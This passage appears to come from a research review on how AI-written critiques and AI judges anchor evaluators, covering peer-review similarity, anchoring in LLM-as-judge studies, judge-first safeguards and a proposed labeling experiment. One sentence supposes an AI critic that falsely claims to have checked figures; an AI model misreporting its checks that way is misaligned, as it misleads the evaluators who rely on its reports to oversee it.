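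Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers, then measured how similar reviews of the same paper were in wording and content, using a model that turns each review into a list of numbers. The AI reviews had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. The gap grew when they compared only the weaknesses and questions. Some of the similarity comes from stock phrases, such as "how does the method handle", which appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers.

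The difference was much smaller in real ICLR 2026 reviews. Baumann and colleagues used a detector's labels to identify the AI-written reviews among all 75,800. AI-written reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the other reviews. People who submit AI-written reviews may use different models and instructions, or edit the text, which would preserve some variety.

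AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. Agreement among three AI reviewers is therefore considerably weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviewers.

### AI judges and earlier scores

If critiques steer human reviewers, a conference may not solve the problem by having an AI do the scoring as well, because earlier verdicts can also steer AI judges. This steering is easier to test in AI judges than in people because a model can judge the same text many times without remembering its previous answers. Researchers can therefore compare its judgments with and without the earlier verdict.

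Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers chose that score at random from values below 4, the acceptance threshold, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this information. Their average drops ranged from almost nothing to 0.7 points. The largest drop was for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The researchers tested only low earlier scores, so it is unclear whether high earlier scores would raise a model's ratings.

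Something about an earlier failed attempt lowered GPT-4.1's ratings even when the earlier score no longer affected them. In a closer test on one summary, the model's score rose by 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score, an anchoring index of 0.27. When the prompt warned it to disregard the earlier score and the revision details, the index fell to about zero. But its average score was still 0.46 points lower than with a prompt that omitted those details, about the same drop as without the warning (0.43). Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points.

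Earlier verdicts also made it harder for the model to correct mistakes. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to recheck 222 cases that an older classifier had mislabelled in a system that screens marketing messages. It corrected 22% when it couldn't see the old label and 11% when it could. On another 219 cases, which the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a deliberately wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label. The same sort of warning therefore worked on one task and failed on another. The models in this study are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may be less influenced by earlier labels.

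There is less evidence on AI judges that assess critiques, as they would in Wang's second track. Kim and colleagues tested whether AI could replace the scientists who had rated the individual criticisms in their study. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 87.9% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. Two experts agreed with each other 85.8% of the time, so the model seems to do as well as a person.

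However, both experts considered 743 of the 908 criticisms in this test correct, and they disagreed on about 129. A judge that approved every criticism without reading the paper would therefore have agreed with an expert about 89% of the time. Claude's agreement rate is no evidence that it checked each criticism carefully, though it may well have. Kim and colleagues list "context anchoring" and too much leniency towards technically detailed criticisms among the failures of AI judges.

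## Judging before reading the critique, and other safeguards

The most obvious safeguard against steering is to make people judge before reading the AI's critique, as AAAI did with its reviewers, but its pilot couldn't show whether this worked. Medical researchers have tested it more directly by varying whether people see an AI's reading before or after making their own.

### Radiologists who read the X-ray first

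Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool estimated how likely each finding was and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own reading first, then saw the output and could revise their reading. The answer key was the majority view of at least ten radiologists.

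| | AI output shown from the start | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Final readings that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI output agreed with the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, and they were no more accurate. Someone who resists all advice equally avoids the AI's mistakes but also misses its corrections, so, as with hiding the verdict, the benefit depends on how often the AI is right. On the clear-cut findings, radiologists who saw the AI output from the start did 2 points better when the AI was right and 4 points worse when it was wrong,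 so the two orders would do equally well if the AI were right 67% of the time. It was right on 94% of all findings, so seeing its output from the start was probably slightly better here. The 67% threshold is rough because the study had only 19 people and the differences were small.

Reading the images before seeing the AI's output mostly led radiologists to ignore it. They changed 70 of 10,560 readings, or about 5% of the readings where they had disagreed with the AI.

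The red triangles clearly influenced the radiologists who saw them from the start. These radiologists reported 48% of the findings that the AI rated just above the 60% cut-off and 20% of those just below it, a jump of 28 points. Among radiologists who read the images before seeing the triangles, the jump was 15 points (from 25% to 40%). Since this second group rarely revised anything, most of their jump presumably reflects how visible the findings were. The 13-point difference between the groups is a decent estimate of the effect of marking a finding. That effect came mainly from findings that weren't dangerous to the animal.

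The study found little sign that seeing the AI output first narrowed radiologists' attention. Among clear-cut findings that the AI had missed, radiologists overlooked 27% when the AI output was there from the start and 25% when they read the images before seeing it. This is weak evidence, because the AI missed only about 16 findings in all. The form may also have protected the radiologists, because it had a separate question for every finding, whether or not the AI had flagged it, while most forms for writing critiques start out empty.

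Reading first took no extra time, at about three minutes per image either way, but it made radiologists a little less inclined to double-check. When they reported a finding the AI hadn't flagged, those who had read first wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the others.

### When judging first helps

A larger experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), found a better trade-off. Trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. The AI recommendation was good in six scenarios and contained a deliberate but plausible error in the other six. Yan randomly assigned 80 trainees to judge first and 80 to see the recommendation first.

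The trainees who judged first got both choices right 53.5% of the time when the advice was misleading, compared with 37.3% for the others. When the advice was good, they got both right 65.2% of the time, compared with 66.2%. On these figures, judging first is better unless the AI is right more than 94% of the time. But Yan's adjusted estimate is that judging first loses nearer 4 or 5 points with good advice, which would lower that threshold to about 78%. That loss was not statistically significant, so it could be zero.

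Good advice from the AI led these trainees to correct a wrong first answer in 19.5% of cases, and misleading advice led them to abandon a right one in 10.3%. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, so they may have had more reason to trust their first reading.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, found no clear difference in diagnostic scores between having the AI give the first opinion and having it give the second. Scores were 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when the AI went first and 6.8 points higher when it went second, a gap that could be due to chance. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the trial, neither arrangement reliably beat the AI on its own.

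Evaluators' judgments are independent only until they see the critique. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), raters agreed on the most likely diagnosis in 66% of cases before they saw an AI's response and in 77% afterwards. A team that relies on independent opinions should therefore save the first judgments as well as the final ones. It should probably also hide the first judgments from the AI critic, because *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that clinicians' input influences an AI's recommendations.

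Judging before seeing the AI's output may work better with critiques than with diagnoses. A radiologist who accepts an AI reading that differs from their own has to abandon their first judgment, whereas an evaluator who has already listed some flaws can add the critic's to the list. Reading the critique afterward also can't narrow the evaluator's search for flaws, although expecting it could make them search less carefully.

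In one experiment, reported in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants recorded a decision before seeing the AI's output. Those decisions were right 60.4% of the time, the same rate as in a session with no AI. If evaluators of summaries behaved the same way, they would be as likely to catch flaws the critique doesn't mention as they are without AI.

Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps to have evaluators judge before they read a critique. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a plan for a similar test, in which reviewers lock their own review and then either get AI feedback or continue unaided for the same length of time. The equal time matters because people find more flaws on a second look even without help. Riley's translators added at least 30% more marks when they went back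 over their own marks.

### More time where the AI is unsure

Judging everything before seeing the critique takes effort that a team may prefer to save for the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, worked out how to do this with time. They model a person choosing between two answers as

odds of an answer = (evidence)^α × (AI's prediction)^β × (prior belief)^γ

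Each bracket is a ratio showing how strongly that source favours one answer over the other. An ideal reasoner has all three exponents equal to 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is greater than 1.

Suppose someone has to predict whether a student will pass a class. The student's record favours a pass by 3 to 1, while the AI predicts a fail, which should count as evidence for a fail at 7 to 3. If the person starts with no leaning either way, the ideal odds of a pass are 3 ÷ 2.33, or about 1.3, so they should overrule the AI. If β is 2, they square the AI's ratio to get 5.4, and the odds of a pass fall to about 0.55, so they wrongly follow the AI.

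Rastogi and colleagues suspected that people stay close to an anchor partly because moving away from it takes time. In their first experiment, 47 people saw an AI's prediction of each student's result and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to make their own. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. People disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25.

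This supports the idea but doesn't isolate anchoring, because people also judge better with more time when there is no AI. The experiment had no unaided group to measure that improvement.

The researchers then proved that, when total time is fixed, it is best to spend the most time on cases where the AI has low confidence and the least on the others. The proof assumes that extra time never hurts on low-confidence cases and never helps on high-confidence ones, where it may only lead people to reject a good prediction.

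A second experiment, with 479 people, tested the rule. Participants could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they had something to contribute. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. A second group had the same timing and also saw whether the confidence was "low" or "high". Two comparison groups had the same average time, one with 17.5 seconds for every student and the other with 10 or 25 seconds at random.

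| | Accuracy, AI wrong with low confidence | Accuracy, all students |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (25 seconds each) | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Same time for every student | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Random times | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time when AI confidence was low | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the confidence shown | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Extra time had almost no effect unless people knew why they had it. Even then, they recovered less than a third of the accuracy they had lost to the AI's wrong predictions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The confidence label may explain most of the improvement, but this wasn't tested, because no group saw the label without the extra time. People who got the extra time without the label also followed the AI less when its confidence was high, perhaps because the long pauses made it seem worse than it was.

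This isn't straightforward to apply to critiques, because a critic can attach a confidence to each flaw it lists but not to the flaws it leaves out, which need more of the evaluator's time. A team would have to estimate where those are, for example by planting flaws and measuring which kinds the critic misses.

### Interfaces that make people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to interrupt automatic agreement with the AI. In one, people clicked a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they decided first and could then update their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

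The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Its mistakes are especially relevant to critiques because they were omissions. It failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, left it off the list of what was on the plate, and suggested replacing something else.

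| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People who could see the plate found the missing ingredient about half the time on their own, but almost never when they were also shown the AI's list. The three forcing designs recovered nearly half of that loss, but they didn't improve results overall or differ significantly from one another.

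Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to measure how much participants enjoy hard thinking, and concluded that the designs mainly helped those who enjoy it. When the AI was wrong, these participants chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with a forcing design, up from 2%. The other half went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two halves improved about equally at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the difference in benefit is less clear than they suggest.

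The people who enjoy thinking also liked the forcing designs less. Their trust in the AI fell from 3.9 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, and their desire for frequent use of the system fell from 3.8 to 3.4. The others' ratings didn't change significantly. Overall, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so user satisfaction is a bad way to choose a safeguard.

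Not every study finds this benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on how 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that such designs can make people rely on the AI more.

### Help on request

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, separately tested advice given only on request. Eighty people judged whether two photos showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When they had to ask for the advice, they asked on only 26.5% of the pairs. They followed requested advice more than advice that appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. They avoided some of the AI's errors by not asking, but also missed some of its correct answers, and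 overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

In a later experiment with 86 people, the advice appeared only when a person's own answer contradicted it. This saves reading time, and people were right more often when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, they ended up agreeing with it in about 38% of cases, compared with 28% when the advice was always visible. In about 26% of these cases they had made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared and they had no reason to reconsider. A tool that shows a critique only when the evaluator's score differs from the critic's would also do nothing about flaws that both missed.

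*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* describes a field experiment at WirelessCar that compared two kinds of AI help in code review. Ten developers each reviewed one code change with an AI summary and a list of concerns at the start, and another with an assistant that answered questions only when asked. The researchers designed the second version partly in response to Tufano's finding that developers comment on lines the AI has already covered. They interviewed the developers but didn't count the flaws found in each review, so the experiment can't show which version led to better reviews.

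Many developers liked the early summary for large or unfamiliar changes. One developer worried about focusing on the AI's suggestions and missing something else, and proposed a compromise in which the AI first explains what the code does and the developer looks for problems before asking it for more. This order keeps most of what people liked about early help without giving them a list of flaws before they search. It might also satisfy the scientific reviewers in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), who wanted support while they worked instead of only afterwards.

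### Safeguards that are only proposals for critiques

Four other ideas seem sensible, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether they help evaluators find what a critique leaves out.

The most direct safeguard is to require evaluators to search the parts the critique didn't flag. Someone evaluating a summary might have to mark every sentence as checked, or report on omissions, before submitting a score. The radiologists' question for every finding worked somewhat like this. But people may tick the boxes without reading, and a thorough search uses up much of the time the critique was supposed to save.

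A critic could also state what it did not check. A general warning probably won't do much, since the students with pruned fault trees largely ignored theirs. A specific statement, such as "I did not compare the casualty figures with the article", at least gives the evaluator something to check. But the statement has to be true, because a critic that wrongly claims to have checked the figures would do more harm than one that doesn't mention them.

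A second critic with a different focus could catch some of what the first one misses. AAAI's system did something similar within a single review, using separate stages for different concerns. Another general critic would help less because AI reviewers' criticisms overlap so much. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) points out that a longer review can fix an omission while adding unsupported allegations. The evaluator then has more to check and perhaps less time to look for other problems.

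Finally, the critic could list flaws without giving a verdict, as AAAI's did. DeepMind's fact-checks suggest that this would make evaluators more accurate when the critic is wrong and somewhat less accurate when it is right.

### A test for a labeling team

A team that uses critiques can measure how much they narrow what evaluators notice. Suppose it plants two flaws in each of 40 expert-checked summaries, then writes two critiques of each summary, one naming only the first flaw and the other only the second. Evaluators see each summary once, with one of the critiques or none, chosen at random. The team then compares how often they catch a flaw that the critique omits with how often they catch the same flaw without a critique.

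Each flaw is left out of half the critiques, so the unflagged flaws are no harder to find than the flagged ones. A third group could list flaws before reading the critique, to test that safeguard. All groups should have the same total time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with a two-sided 5% significance test, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

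For a fall from 50% to 35%, this formula gives 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 170 judgments per group. Spadini's experiment on code had about a quarter as many. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take about 385 per group. Even if the team gets exactly 50% and 35% with 170 judgments in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 5 to 25 percentage points.

These numbers apply only if every judgment comes from a different person. A careful evaluator will catch many flaws and a careless one will miss many, so ten judgments from one person provide less information than ten from different people. If each person supplies *m* judgments that correlate at *ρ*, the team should multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the 170 judgments become about 323, which requires 33 people per group instead of 17. The analysis also has to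 account for this correlation, as Yan did by grouping each trainee's answers in the statistical model.

The team should count a planted flaw as caught only if the evaluator identifies that specific flaw, and whoever decides this shouldn't know the evaluator's group. The planted flaws should be subtle enough that people have to compare the summary with its source to find them, unlike the squirrels in the translation test. A real critic doesn't miss flaws at random, so the team should then repeat the comparison with the critic's own critiques and the planted flaws it missed.

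The answer key needs the same care. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, judged against the original labels, seeing the AI's output changed 184 decisions from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong. Judged against an independent standard on the 27 unambiguous images, it changed 61 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. The net gain fell from 4.9 points to 1.5.

Teams can take some of their material from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which provides five datasets of long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts confirmed that a solution was correct or identified its errors. These errors are serious enough to make the final answer wrong, so a team could add smaller errors and show evaluators a critique that mentions only those. The evaluators would need to know the subject. Otherwise,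 they might catch so few of the serious errors unaided that a critique could hardly lower the rate.
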